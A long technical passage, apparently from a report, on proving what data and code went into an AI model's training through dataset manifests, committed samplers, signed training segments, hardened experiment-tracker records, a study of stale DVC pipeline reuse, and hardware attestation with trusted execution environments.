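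Mixture weights, which set how often the training code draws from each source, can change the model a great deal without changing the root. For example, a dataset might contain 99 billion tokens of web text and 1 billion tokens from an encyclopedia. In a 100-billion-token run that draws from each source in proportion to its size, the model trains on the encyclopedia about once. If the developer gives the encyclopedia a weight of 20%, the model trains on it about 20 times and misses about a fifth of the web text. Both runs have accurate manifests with the same root.

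The sampler, the code that picks the records for each batch, therefore needs a commitment too. In the public mode that Akgül and colleagues describe, a random number generator computes each batch from a shared seed and the step number. The trainer publishes the seed and the sampler's version alongside the root. Anyone who has these and the rest of the sampler's settings can calculate which records belong in each batch. Alder's run had 1,875 steps in each pass, so step 2,000 used the 125th batch of the second pass, and an auditor could name the 64 conversations in it. Without the seed, the root is compatible with any order, including the poisonous orders that C2PA warns about, and with a run that left out half the conversations.

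It is better to draw the seed after fixing the data, and from a source the producer does not control. A producer that picks its own seed can try thousands and keep one that gives a convenient order. If the seed is public before the data is fixed, a data contributor could arrange for their records to appear together near the end of the run.

Publishing the seed reduces privacy because it reveals which positions in the dataset each batch used. Akgül and colleagues therefore offer a private mode that hides the positions but still proves that the records belong to the committed dataset. Outsiders can't replay a run in this mode, so the researchers suggest alternating between public and private stretches.

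Real runs also depart from the plan. If the error spikes, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the next few hundred batches. The producer can log a signed amendment before the job resumes. An auditor may reasonably ask about an amendment that appears only after the run.

### Proving that a record was in or out

A membership path proves that a record is in the manifest, but not that the model trained on it. If the run stopped before finishing a full pass, or gave the record's source a low weight, the sampler may never have drawn the record. To show that the sampler drew it, the producer also needs the committed sampler and evidence that the job followed it.

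Many disputes are instead about whether data was excluded from training. A novelist wants to know that a model did not train on her book, and a customer wants to know that it did not train on the test questions. Showing exclusion requires proving two claims, and the second is much harder to prove.

To prove the narrower claim that the manifest does not contain a certain record, the producer can sort the leaves by digest and show the two neighbouring leaves between which the record's digest would fall. For a billion documents, the two paths to the root take 1,920 bytes. Someone has to check once that the whole list is sorted, because a dishonest producer could otherwise hide the record elsewhere in the tree. The outsider also has to be able to compute the record's digest, which is impossible if the digest includes a secret salt or private metadata. A producer may therefore have to choose between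 hiding guessable records and letting outsiders look for their own records.

This proof covers only an exact sequence of bytes. A copy of the novel with one extra space has an unrelated digest, and so does a web page that quotes three chapters. Finding near-copies requires searching the text itself, which an auditor with confidential access to the snapshot could do.

A manifest cannot by itself establish the broader claim that the model trained on nothing outside it. Alder could commit to 120,000 conversations, log the root on time, answer every membership query correctly, and still train the model on a million other documents. Ruling this out requires evidence about the training run itself. The manifest is still necessary because it defines which data counts as undeclared.

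Fine-tuning complicates exclusion further. Even perfect evidence about Alder's run would not show that the novel is absent from the training data of `base-8b`.

### Quotas on what the sampler draws

Some claims concern the make-up of the data, for example that no more than a certain share came from medical records. Akgül and colleagues add counters for claims of this kind. The producer sorts records into bins and sets a limit for each. The training proof then has to satisfy

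Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

where the sum runs over all the steps in one pass through the data. The vector eₜ marks which records the sampler drew at step t, the matrix M assigns each record to its bins, and γ lists the limits. If Alder limits billing disputes to 10,000 per pass, a verifier can check that the run stayed under the limit without learning which conversations it used.

The counters use the labels, so a billing dispute that Alder labelled "other" doesn't count towards the limit. The verifier has to either trust whoever did the labelling or inspect a sample.

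Akgül and colleagues tested the system on two fine-tuning sets, one of 200,000 examples and a mixed English and Chinese one of 120,000, and report zero quota violations. This is weak evidence of how well the quotas work, because the software aborts any run that breaks one, so every run that finishes has zero violations. The datasets are also several thousand times smaller than the billion documents above. The commitment itself would scale to that size easily, but the zero-knowledge proof that the training followed it takes far more computation.

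### Data that does not exist yet

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Nobody can hash these attempts, called rollouts, before training starts, because the model produces them during training. The same is true of synthetic text generated during the run.

The producer can still commit to what exists at the start: the tasks, the grader's code, the starting weights, and the rules for generating and selecting attempts. It then extends the commitment as the run proceeds. In each round, the job would

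- generate the rollouts and store them in full
- hash each one with its score and the digest of the checkpoint that produced it
- build a small Merkle tree over the round and append its root to the log
- only then update the weights

A round of 512 tasks with 16 attempts each produces 8,192 rollouts, and a membership path within the round takes 13 digests, or 416 bytes. The roots of 10,000 rounds add up to 320 kilobytes, while the 82 million transcripts from those rounds take up more storage.

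The order of the rounds needs protection too. The producer can include the previous round's root when hashing the next round, so that changing an early round changes every later root. A transparency log can also supply a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that the current log is the old one with entries added only at the end. C2PA's checkpoint manifests fit this pattern, because each new manifest can list data that did not exist at the previous checkpoint.

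A growing commitment is weaker than one made in advance because the producer could generate a hundred attempts, log the ten it likes and discard the rest. Selecting the best attempts is also a normal training method, so the log should include the discarded attempts, or at least their number, if anyone will rely on claims about selection. If the model searched the web during a rollout, the transcript has to include the pages it received, since the same search may give different results a week later. When the text comes from another company's model, the developer can hash the output but usually has to trust the company about which model wrote it.

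### Apache Sourcelume

Manifests are more useful if different producers write them the same way. The Apache Software Foundation's Sourcelume project aims for this consistency. It builds on existing standards for describing datasets and adds signed records and a registry where people can look them up. Sourcelume became a top-level Apache project in August 2026, according to *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026).

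The first provenance records were for datasets and covered origin, licence and chain of custody. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a newer type for models. A model's training record refers to the dataset records by fixed identifiers and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and its share of the total. A disclosure field is set to "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". The last option is sensible because it lets a producer that won't reveal its data say so in machine-readable form.

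The token shares fill part of the gap left by mixture weights, but they don't fix the order of the batches. The identifiers fix the data only if the dataset records behind them contain digests. If an identifier leads only to a description and a download link, the data can change while the identifier stays the same, as with a web address.

So far, Sourcelume has shown that its format can describe a real dataset. Nierbeck and Goodyear tested the dataset record on DFM Mímir, a public training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project, and checked it dataset by dataset against the tables in the corpus's own report. This is a good test of whether the format can hold the necessary details, but it doesn't test whether the tables are correct. For models, they provide a public sample project that demonstrates the record on a tiny model.

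Nierbeck and Goodyear also write that model producers "know exactly what they trained on". That seems optimistic, given Google's trouble matching its storage logs to particular models. A producer may publish a record it believes is complete but that leaves out a dataset somebody added through a side script.

Sourcelume lets anyone downstream verify "who said it and that it hasn't changed", according to Goodyear, who chairs the project and is quoted in MyChesCo's *Apache Projects Advance as AI, Streaming Demands Grow*. It does not judge whether a producer's claims are true. The Coalition for Secure AI takes a similar view of signed claims in general, saying that a producer caught lying loses the trust of its customers. That penalty works only if somebody can catch the lie, and a signed record of training data gives them little to check unless a digest was logged before the run.

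## Isolated builds and long interactive training jobs

A logged data manifest is useful to an auditor only if there is evidence that the training job read the listed data. For ordinary software, a build platform provides this evidence by controlling the job from start to finish. That control is harder to maintain over a large training run, which lasts for weeks, stops and restarts many times, and often changes along the way.

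### The build that SLSA assumes

SLSA models a build as a single, independent execution. The control plane fetches the initial dependencies, sets up an environment and starts the job, which then runs whatever steps the engineer wrote. At Level 3, the job cannot reach other jobs or the signing key.

This suits a compiler, which typically runs from a script for a few minutes without intervention. An engineer who finds a mistake fixes the source and builds again. Chaudhuri and colleagues list short, cheap build cycles among the features of ordinary software development that may not carry over to AI.

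Isolation keeps other jobs from interfering with a build. A hermetic build also limits what the job itself can read. According to SLSA's *Requirements*, part of an early draft of the specification, the engineer must declare every step, source and dependency up front, using references that cannot later point to something else. The build then runs without network access. A job that downloads the newest version of a library halfway through can be isolated but not hermetic.

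The draft required hermetic builds at SLSA 4, its highest level. That level also required:

- no user parameters beyond the location of the source and the script to run
- a complete list of dependencies, including the initial state of the machine
- bit-for-bit reproducible output, or a justification for why this was impossible
- agreement by two trusted people on every change to the source
- rare, logged access to the platform, with approval from several people

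Parts of this are achievable for ordinary packages. *SLSA*, a document from the Linux company SUSE, reports that SUSE's build service meets the level's source requirements, including two-person review. But the SLSA project left hermetic builds out of version 1.0 because it expected to revise the requirement in ways that would break existing implementations. The current version lists fixed dependencies, hermetic builds, complete dependency lists and reproducibility only as possible requirements for a future Build Level 4.

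A training run could meet some of these requirements fairly easily. Its developers can pin the library versions and put all the settings in a reviewed configuration file. Declaring every input before the run starts is much harder.

### Interruptions and changes in large runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled almost all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

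The other 47 interruptions were planned and included firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset, so fewer than 47 may have altered the training itself. Meta also adjusted the data mix several times during the run. It raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and cut back on data it had come to consider low quality. Later it lengthened the context window in six stages, training at each length until tests showed that the model had adapted. Meta could not have declared all these changes before the first step, because some decisions depended on how the model was doing.

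Newer runs are larger and fail about as often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate was 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. Some runs fail less often. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese models, reports an average of four days between hardware failures and a longest gap of 21 days.

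Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, 17.3% of all incidents on the company's platform. A month-long job on 9,600 GPUs had 125 incidents, 31 of them manual restarts.

ByteDance's system can replace the training code without tearing down the environment. It stops the job immediately for an urgent fix, but holds less urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default. A restart that looks like routine recovery from a hardware fault may therefore also introduce new code. The system records each modification in a database. These records are useful for provenance, but an outsider would need them to be signed and tied to particular checkpoints.

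Reusing the environment conflicts with Level 3 if each restart counts as a new build, because leftovers from one stretch of training could affect the next. But reuse is much faster. In a test by Wan and colleagues on 16,384 GPUs, a full restart took 768 seconds to schedule and an in-place update took 65, a difference of about 3,200 GPU-hours per restart. In-place recovery also often works. *Leto* (2026) cites a 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. Starting new containers on the same machines might be a reasonable compromise.

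At 100,000 GPUs, what counts as a restart becomes less clear. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a GPU or server would fail every 18 minutes and that restarting the whole job would take up to 10 minutes. Their system instead divides the GPUs into replicas, each of which trains on part of the data. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out and the others continue. The replica later copies the current state from the others and rejoins, contributing a gradient of zero (no adjustment to the weights) for the step in which it catches up.

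This raised effective training time from 44% to 80%, but it makes the amount of data behind each step vary. An auditor therefore can no longer determine exactly which records influenced a step from the seed and sampler settings alone, and also needs a list of the replicas that contributed.

### Google's controls and three ways to collect provenance

Google had long supervised its ordinary builds when it began working on provenance for models. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the internal system from which SLSA grew. Borg runs jobs on Google's clusters, and the authorization system aims to stop any employee acting alone from changing production software.

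An engineer other than the author must approve each code change. A locked-down build system then compiles the code and signs a certificate that lists its sources, dependencies and parameters. When someone submits a job, Borg checks the code and configuration against a policy. By default, Borg gives credentials for other services only to jobs that pass. Another process rechecks running jobs at least once a day. In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check by giving a reason, and the system then logs the job and alerts the security team.

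Google makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says is not well suited to human review before deployment. It uses other controls there but does not say what they are. Even without the exception, a check on whether a job may start would not record what the job reads over the following weeks.

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training is harder to supervise because it often consists of ad hoc steps across several systems, with no central configuration listing them, and can rely on specialized hardware that complicates sandboxing. Because training is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running process. A platform that records only what the engineer requested at the start will miss these additions. Google concluded that to reach a high SLSA level, developers would need custom, reusable training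 services that support accelerators and generate provenance outside the control of whoever started the job.

Google's three ways of tracing a job's inputs are library logs, storage logs and a sandbox that enforces a declared list of inputs. Suppose a job reads its main dataset through a standard library, while an engineer's helper script opens a file of extra examples directly. The library's log records the dataset and its version but misses the extra file. The storage logs record both reads, but only as file accesses that somebody has to match to datasets, and they may miss later reads if the job has copied the file to a local disk. The sandbox would block the helper script until the engineer declared the extra file. The sandbox gives the most complete record, but only if the organisation makes every team use it.

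Google was considering a compromise that would use less sandboxing and fill gaps in the platform's record with storage logs. All three methods depend on good record-keeping, so Google advises organisations to start by giving every model and dataset a unique identifier and never changing a version once it exists.

Google's public work since then has mostly concerned signing models. In April 2025, Google still described automatic signing by the training framework as something for "an ideal world". Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers who train on a cloud platform to publish a provenance attestation as well. It says users could then confirm that the model "was trained following the specific instructions defined in your training script". That claim is too strong for a run that engineers changed by hand, because the script would contain only some of the instructions.

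Google recommends Binary Authorization to its cloud customers as one of several tools for protecting models and data (Curry and Beanish, 2025, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*). In July 2026 it also released k8s-aibom, which watches live clusters and lists the AI components running on them (Mitchell, 2026, *Google open-sources k8s-aibom for live AI workload audits*). Like log mining, k8s-aibom doesn't rely on developers to register their work, but it is designed to find unregistered AI workloads rather than trace what went into a model's weights.

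### Attesting a run in segments

Engineers can't declare all the inputs to a two-month training run in advance, but they can usually do so for the next segment of it. They can therefore split the run at every restart or intervention and treat each segment as a separate build.

1. Log the plan. Before training starts, the platform logs the data manifest, code, configuration, starting weights and the list of people who may approve changes.
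2. Open a segment. The platform hashes the checkpoint that the job is about to load and refuses to continue unless it is the logged starting point or a checkpoint that the platform has signed. It records the code, configuration, data and machines.
3. Sign each checkpoint as the job writes it. The digest has to cover the optimizer's state and the position in the data as well as the weights.
4. Close the segment when the job stops or somebody changes it. The platform signs a provenance statement for the last usable checkpoint, lists the starting checkpoint as a dependency, and gives the reason for stopping.
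5. Record who approved any change. One person requests it, and another signs an approval that names the change and the checkpoint from which it takes effect. The next segment lists this approval as a dependency.
6. Log an index of all the segments at the end, including any that the engineers abandoned.

The paperwork is manageable. A run with 466 interruptions would need 467 statements of a few kilobytes each. A standing rule could allow most restarts after hardware faults, so people would have to approve only deliberate changes. Software can also make changes. ByteDance's system, for example, can automatically revert recent code when a restart fails, and the record should then identify the rule that triggered the change. For emergencies, a developer could copy Google's arrangement and let one engineer act alone, with a logged reason and an immediate alert.

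Hashing need not take long either. At about 14 bytes per parameter for weights and optimizer state, a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model is roughly 5.7 terabytes. If 2,000 servers each hash their own share at a gigabyte per second, they finish in about three seconds. Some systems, such as ByteDance's, also resume from copies in the training machines' memory, so the platform has to check those copies as well as the files in storage.

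If replicas drop out every few minutes, starting a new segment each time makes little sense. The platform can instead close a segment at regular checkpoints and attach a log of which replicas contributed to each step.

### A run with two restarts and one learning-rate change

Suppose Alder trains its own base model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. A GPU fails at step 31,420. Training has become unstable by step 58,000, so the engineers halve the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A network fault stops the job at step 74,650.

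| Segment | Starting checkpoint | Steps kept | Learning rate | Why it ended | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0a11… (initial weights) | 1–31,000 | As planned | GPU fault | 5f3c… |
| 2 | 5f3c… | 31,001–58,000 | As planned | Learning-rate change | b872… |
| 3 | b872… | 58,001–74,000 | Half | Network fault | e09d… |
| 4 | e09d… | 74,001–100,000 | Half | Finished | 41fa… |

Alder lost 420 and 650 steps to the two faults, so the job computed 101,070 steps to keep 100,000. The lost steps did not affect the final weights, but the record should mention them because the training log will cover those steps twice.

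The main entries for segment 3 would look like this:

```
"subject": [
  {"name": "step-74000", "digest": {"merkleRoot": "e09d…"}}
],
"externalParameters": {
  "config": "base.yaml",
  "learningRateScale": 0.5            // the change
},
"resolvedDependencies": [
  {"name": "step-58000",      "digest": {"merkleRoot": "b872…"}},
  {"name": "training-code",   "digest": {"gitCommit": "f27b…"}},
  {"name": "training-data",   "digest": {"merkleRoot": "8ac4…"}},
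  {"name": "change-approval", "digest": {"sha256": "3d60…"}}
]
```

The approval, 3d60…, is a separate statement with the instruction "from checkpoint b872… onwards, use half the planned learning rate". The colleague who agreed to the change signs the statement, which also names the engineer who requested it. Without the checkpoint's digest, someone could reuse the approval to make the same change at another point in the run.

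A verifier starts from the final weights, 41fa…, and finds the statement that has them as its subject. From there it follows the chain back through e09d…, b872… and 5f3c… to the initial weights that Alder logged before training. At each link, the verifier checks the signature, confirms that the step numbers are continuous, and looks for an approval if the code, data or settings changed. It should reject segment 4 if the learning rate went from the halved value back to the planned one without another approval.

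Not every run forms a single chain. Meta produced the final pre-trained Llama 3 model by averaging several checkpoints, so its last statement would need several parents. Engineers may also try two learning rates from the same checkpoint and keep the better result. A verifier working backwards from the final model won't find the abandoned attempt, so the index should include it.

### Interventions that leave no record

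Suppose instead that an engineer at Alder halves the learning rate at step 58,000 without asking anyone. Whether the record shows this depends on how they do it.

If the engineer edits the configuration and restarts the job through the platform, segment 3 will list a new configuration and no approval. If they edit the saved checkpoint, its digest will no longer match b872… and the platform will not load it. If they continue training on another cluster and copy the result back, no signed segment will end in the copied checkpoint, so the chain will have a gap.

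The engineer could avoid all of these checks if the training code read a shared settings file every 100 steps. Teams might add this feature so they can adjust a job without stopping it. The engineer could then change the learning rate by editing the file, and the platform would not detect the change. The record would still show the planned learning rate for the whole run, and every signature and link would be valid. Even Level 3 allows this, because SLSA's isolation rule permits outside influence that the job itself requested.

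Some evidence may survive, but somebody has to check it. The job might print the learning rate in its training log, and the engineer can't rewrite that log later if the platform has signed its digest. Storage logs would show the job reading a settings file that the segment did not declare. An auditor who recomputed the steps after 58,000 would probably notice that the weights diverged.

A better defence is to make each segment hermetic. The training machines still have to communicate with one another, but SLSA treats all the machines in a distributed build as one environment. The platform can let them exchange data within the job and block everything else except the declared inputs. Engineers would then have to change settings through the control plane, which would save a checkpoint and open a new segment. Some live changes should remain easy, such as the extra diagnostic tracing that Meta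 switched on during the Llama 3 run without restarting the job. A platform could allow these changes from a reviewed list of settings that do not affect the weights.

Hermetic segments don't protect against faulty hardware, which can alter the weights without anyone intervening. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, an error Meta traced to a faulty server. A segment containing such an error would still have a valid record, but if the record lists the machines, the developer can find every checkpoint that the faulty server helped produce. This could be useful, since Meta traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors in its 32,000-GPU job to seven servers.

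## Experiment trackers and metadata stores as training records

Few teams have a platform that signs every segment of a training run. For most, the only record is in an experiment tracker, software that saves each run's settings and results so that engineers can compare runs. Some teams also use a metadata store, which keeps similar records for a whole pipeline. These tools hold most of the facts a provenance statement needs. But they were made for colleagues who trust one another, so they do little to stop someone from changing a record or leaving something out.

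### What the tools record

- MLflow, an open-source tracker, treats each execution of a training script as a run. It records the run's parameters, metrics, code version, start and end times, and output files. For a dataset, MLflow stores a name, a digest, the source and sometimes the column types and summary statistics.
- Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial tracker, records similar facts about runs. It also keeps versioned datasets and models, each with a manifest of its files, as W&B's *Artifact* explains.
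- ML Metadata, a Google library, stores three main kinds of entry in an SQL database. Cloud Native Now's *The Most Crucial Component in an ML Pipeline is Invisible* lists them as artifacts, executions (the steps of a pipeline) and contexts (such as the pipeline as a whole).
- Kubeflow Pipelines runs machine-learning workflows on Kubernetes clusters. It saves the status of each task and the availability of artifacts in ML Metadata, according to Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*.
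- Data Version Control (DVC) works alongside Git. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, describe its main file, `dvc.yaml`, which lists the command, dependencies, parameters and outputs of each stage. DVC reruns a stage only when one of the listed inputs or the stage's definition changes.
- OpenLineage is a specification for events that describe which datasets a job read and wrote. Other software collects and stores the events.

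The vocabulary differs, but all six describe a graph of runs and artifacts. Edges lead from each artifact to the runs that used it, and from each run to the artifacts it produced. In Alder's graph, edges would lead from `support-chats` and `base-8b` to run-0417, and from there to `helpdesk-8b`. Following the edges backwards from a model gives its ancestry. This is nearly the same information as in SLSA provenance.

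### Locks in current versions

W&B comes closest to a fixed record. Nobody can change an artifact's manifest once it is logged, although users can delete the artifact, and a team's expiry policy may delete it automatically. Aliases such as "latest" can move from one version to another. W&B has added protected aliases, which only a registry administrator can assign, but administrators can still move them.

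MLflow 3.4 introduced an experimental feature for applications built on language models. It records the Git branch, the commit and any uncommitted changes, and links them to traces, which are logs of an application's calls. Trace metadata is immutable, according to MLflow, but this does not apply to the parameters of a training run.

Kubeflow still used ML Metadata in its 26.03 release. In *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs*, Kubeflow developer HumairAK (2025) proposed moving the records into the project's own database for version 3.0. The design forbids changes to a task once its run has ended, but an AI-generated code review posted in the discussion found that the draft did not yet enforce this. The proposal was still open in June 2026.

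None of these features signs a record. *Atlas* makes the same criticism of trackers in general, that they typically provide only unauthenticated metadata.

### Why a tracker is weak evidence

Experiment trackers rely on the training job to report on itself. An engineer adds a line such as `mlflow.log_param("lr", 0.001)` to the script, and MLflow saves whatever value the script passes. The script could log a learning rate of 0.001 and train with 0.01. Automatic logging prevents some honest mistakes, but it also runs inside the job. On a large job, a single process may report for every machine. Databricks, for example, tells its users to log from only one process so that each metric appears once.

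People can also change the record later. W&B documents how to edit a run's configuration after the run finishes, and its *Analytics and Query API* lists updating a completed experiment's metrics as a use of the API. By default, MLflow writes to a local directory, where anyone with access to the files can alter them. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* shows how to delete a run with one call.

Many records identify data by name alone. In an example from the Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, the dataset version is the text "v3", typed into the configuration by hand. Even a field called "digest" may not depend on the data. W&B hashes the address itself when it doesn't support that type of address, so the digest stays the same when the data at that address changes. MLflow accepts any digest the caller supplies and computes one only if none is given.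 For large evaluation sets, MLflow hashes only rows from the beginning and end, so someone could replace a test question in the middle without changing the digest.

The digest in MLflow's own example, 2a1e42c4, is also too short to prevent deliberate substitution. It has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. Someone with a clean dataset and a contaminated one could make trivial changes to both until a clean version and a contaminated version shared a digest. With about 55,000 versions of each, the chance of a match is one in two. This attack is infeasible against SHA-256.

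Missing entries are the hardest problem to detect. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* shows how developers using its Nemotron training code declare a dataset's inputs by writing a method that returns a list of addresses. If the method leaves one out, the lineage graph has one fewer edge but looks just as complete. An engineer can also switch tracking off for a run, or delete a run that gave an awkward result. Because the runs are unrelated, the list shows no gap where one is missing, as a chain of signed segments would.

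### An honest mismatch

Suppose an engineer at Alder adds a line to the training script that skips conversations longer than 4,000 tokens, and starts the fine-tune without committing the edit. The job uses Neptune, another tracker, which saves uncommitted changes in a file alongside the run. A GPU fails just after the checkpoint at step 2,000. By then the engineer has decided to keep the long conversations, so they delete the line, add one that prints progress more often, and resume the run.

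According to Neptune's legacy documentation, resuming a run overwrites the file that records code changes. The tracker now shows commit a41f… plus a harmless edit to the printed output, as if that code had run for all 3,750 steps. Training actually excluded the long conversations for the first 2,000 steps, and the reason does not appear in any saved version of the code. An auditor who recomputed those steps from the record would get different weights and might suspect fraud.

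Other trackers may never record an uncommitted edit. By default, W&B saves only the latest commit hash, according to its *Save and diff code*, and disables code saving for all teams until an administrator turns it on. The Kempner Institute therefore tells researchers to commit their changes before launching a run.

### A replay of 714 DVC pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often a similar mismatch arises in real DVC projects, where engineers declare each stage's dependencies themselves. If a declaration is incomplete, DVC may reuse an old result after the code behind it has changed.

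In October 2026 the researchers collected 3,524 candidate repositories and kept 714 that had at least two stages, Python code they could analyse and ten or more usable commits. For each of 38,083 commits, their program worked out which stages DVC's rule would rerun. It also made its own list of each stage's dependencies by following the imports from the stage's script and looking for the names of configuration files in the code. The researchers counted a commit as a stale reuse if DVC's rule would reuse a stage although something on the program's list had changed. They ignored changes to comments and formatting.

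| What triggers a rerun | Share of stages rerun | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| All of these and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Environment files set library versions and similar settings. Stale reuse affected 31% of the pipelines at least once. Incomplete declarations were much more common than stale results. In the latest version of each repository, 54% of the stages that ran Python code left at least one local code file undeclared, and 6% did not declare their own script. Most of these omissions are harmless for long periods, because the undeclared file rarely changes on its own.

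The researchers checked 40 flagged commits by hand. They found a real undeclared dependency in 36, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the stage's output. That suggests about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. They also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages, but only three gave a usable comparison, which is too few to estimate a rate. The output had changed in one of the three. Many of the other reruns failed because a file or package was missing, which is a sign of incomplete records.

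The 3.3% figure is probably an underestimate for these projects, because the program could not detect files opened through computed paths. Its implications for large AI developers are less clear, because many public repositories are course or personal projects, and companies may declare their dependencies either more or less carefully.

One affected project was the published pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce initial home values. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line of the evaluation script, which had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have prevented them from falling below 1. The evaluation stage did not declare that script as a dependency, so DVC would have reused the evaluation from before the correction. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers declared the scripts, and in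 none of the 141 after.

Evaluation stages generally had the highest rate of stale results. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training stages. A developer may therefore sign an attestation containing a test score from an earlier version of the code.

A signature would not have exposed the stale reuse. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that checks signed records against the declared dependencies, and it approved all 1,237 commits with stale reuse. A record that names the Git commit of the whole repository is more useful because the commit covers every local file, declared or not. But the record must name the commit at which the stage last ran, which may be much older than the commit being released.

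### Turning a tracker entry into evidence

A team can keep its tracker and add a small service that the training job doesn't control. The service needs read access to the tracker, the job scheduler and the storage system.

1. Record a digest for every input. The service refuses to start a job with uncommitted changes, and takes the commit and container image from the scheduler. It computes full SHA-256 digests for the base model and the data manifest. MLflow's option to supply a digest is useful here, since the service can pass in the dataset's Merkle root.
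2. Export the run as soon as it ends. The service copies the parameters, metrics, artifacts and lineage edges into one file with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always gives the same digest. For a long run, it makes an export at every checkpoint, because people can also edit entries during the run.
3. Sign the export with a key that the job cannot reach. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest the in-toto format, with the measurements in the predicate. As with Level 2 provenance, the service should disclose which fields it merely copied from the job.
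4. Put the digest of the signed export in a transparency log, to expose later edits to the tracker. The service should also log a numbered entry when each run starts, so that a deleted or abandoned run leaves a number with no export.
5. Compare the export with the storage access logs, and sign the result of the comparison as a separate statement.

Recipients also need a list of which keys may sign what, like the one in an in-toto layout. In one of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's tests, a model team signed a passing result for its own robustness test. A gate that checked only the signature's validity accepted the result, but their full gate rejected it because the policy did not authorise that team's key for the test. All these checks take only about 42 microseconds per record.

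The comparison with storage logs is the only step that can reveal an input the job failed to report. It works best if the storage system keeps old versions of files, because W&B then records a version identifier for each external file, which the service can match to the exact version in the access log. Without old versions, W&B can detect an overwritten file but cannot recover the original.

If the log for run-0417 lists a file that is missing from the export, Alder has to find out whether the file's contents reached the model. If the export lists a dataset that is missing from the log, the job may have used a cached copy or may not have used the dataset at all. Someone outside the training team should keep the access logs, since an engineer who could edit both records could make them match.

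## Binding a checkpoint to attested hardware

A signed export from an experiment tracker is only as trustworthy as the service that signs it, and Alder owns the service that signs its exports. An outsider who suspects Alder needs a signature that Alder's staff cannot produce at will. Chip makers offer one through the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and can sign a report of what it loaded. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that with a TEE, a cloud provider may run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

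The main TEEs in current servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. An administrator can still switch the virtual machine off but should not be able to read or alter what runs inside it.

The signed report, called a quote, describes a machine. Turning it into evidence about a checkpoint takes several more steps.

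### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose Alder's 120,000 support conversations belong to a client, who will let Alder train on them only with code the client has reviewed. The client encrypts the dataset and runs a service that holds the key. Alder then repeats its fine-tune inside a protected virtual machine.

1. Measured boot. As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each layer of software before running it, including the boot loader, the kernel, the root filesystem and the agent that will launch the training job. The TEE keeps these digests, known as measurements.
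2. Fresh challenge. The client's service sends a random number that it has never used before. The virtual machine generates a key pair and asks the processor for a quote containing the measurements, the random number and the digest of the new public key. Because of the random number, Alder can't reply with an old quote from a machine it has since changed.
3. Comparison. The service checks that the quote's signature leads back to the chip maker through valid certificates. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the digests that it expects from a good machine. Somebody has to compute these beforehand from the reviewed software.
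4. Key release. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key so that only the holder of the virtual machine's private key can read it. Alder therefore gains nothing by passing along a quote from some other machine.
5. Signing. When training ends, the agent hashes the new weights and signs the digest with the same private key.

Steps 2 to 4 can protect weights as well as data. In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for doing this. A model's builder lists the measurements of approved software, and a key service decrypts the weights only for a machine whose measurements match. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the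 GPU.

### How the quote connects to the checkpoint

The processor signs the quote before training starts, so the quote can't contain the digest of a checkpoint that does not exist yet. The key pair from step 2 connects the two:

Q = Sign_chip(m, r, H(pk))

A = Sign_sk(H(Q), run, code, data, base model, checkpoint)

Here Q is the quote, m the measurements, r the random number, and pk and sk the virtual machine's public and private keys. A is the final statement, which for Alder would name run-0417, commit a41f…, data root 9e02…, base model c06b… and checkpoint 7c4e….

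The digest H(pk) inside the quote ties this checkpoint to this run. A verifier checks that the chip signed Q, that the key that signed A matches the digest in Q, and that A names the file being verified. Without H(pk), Alder could attach a genuine quote from one machine to weights from anywhere.

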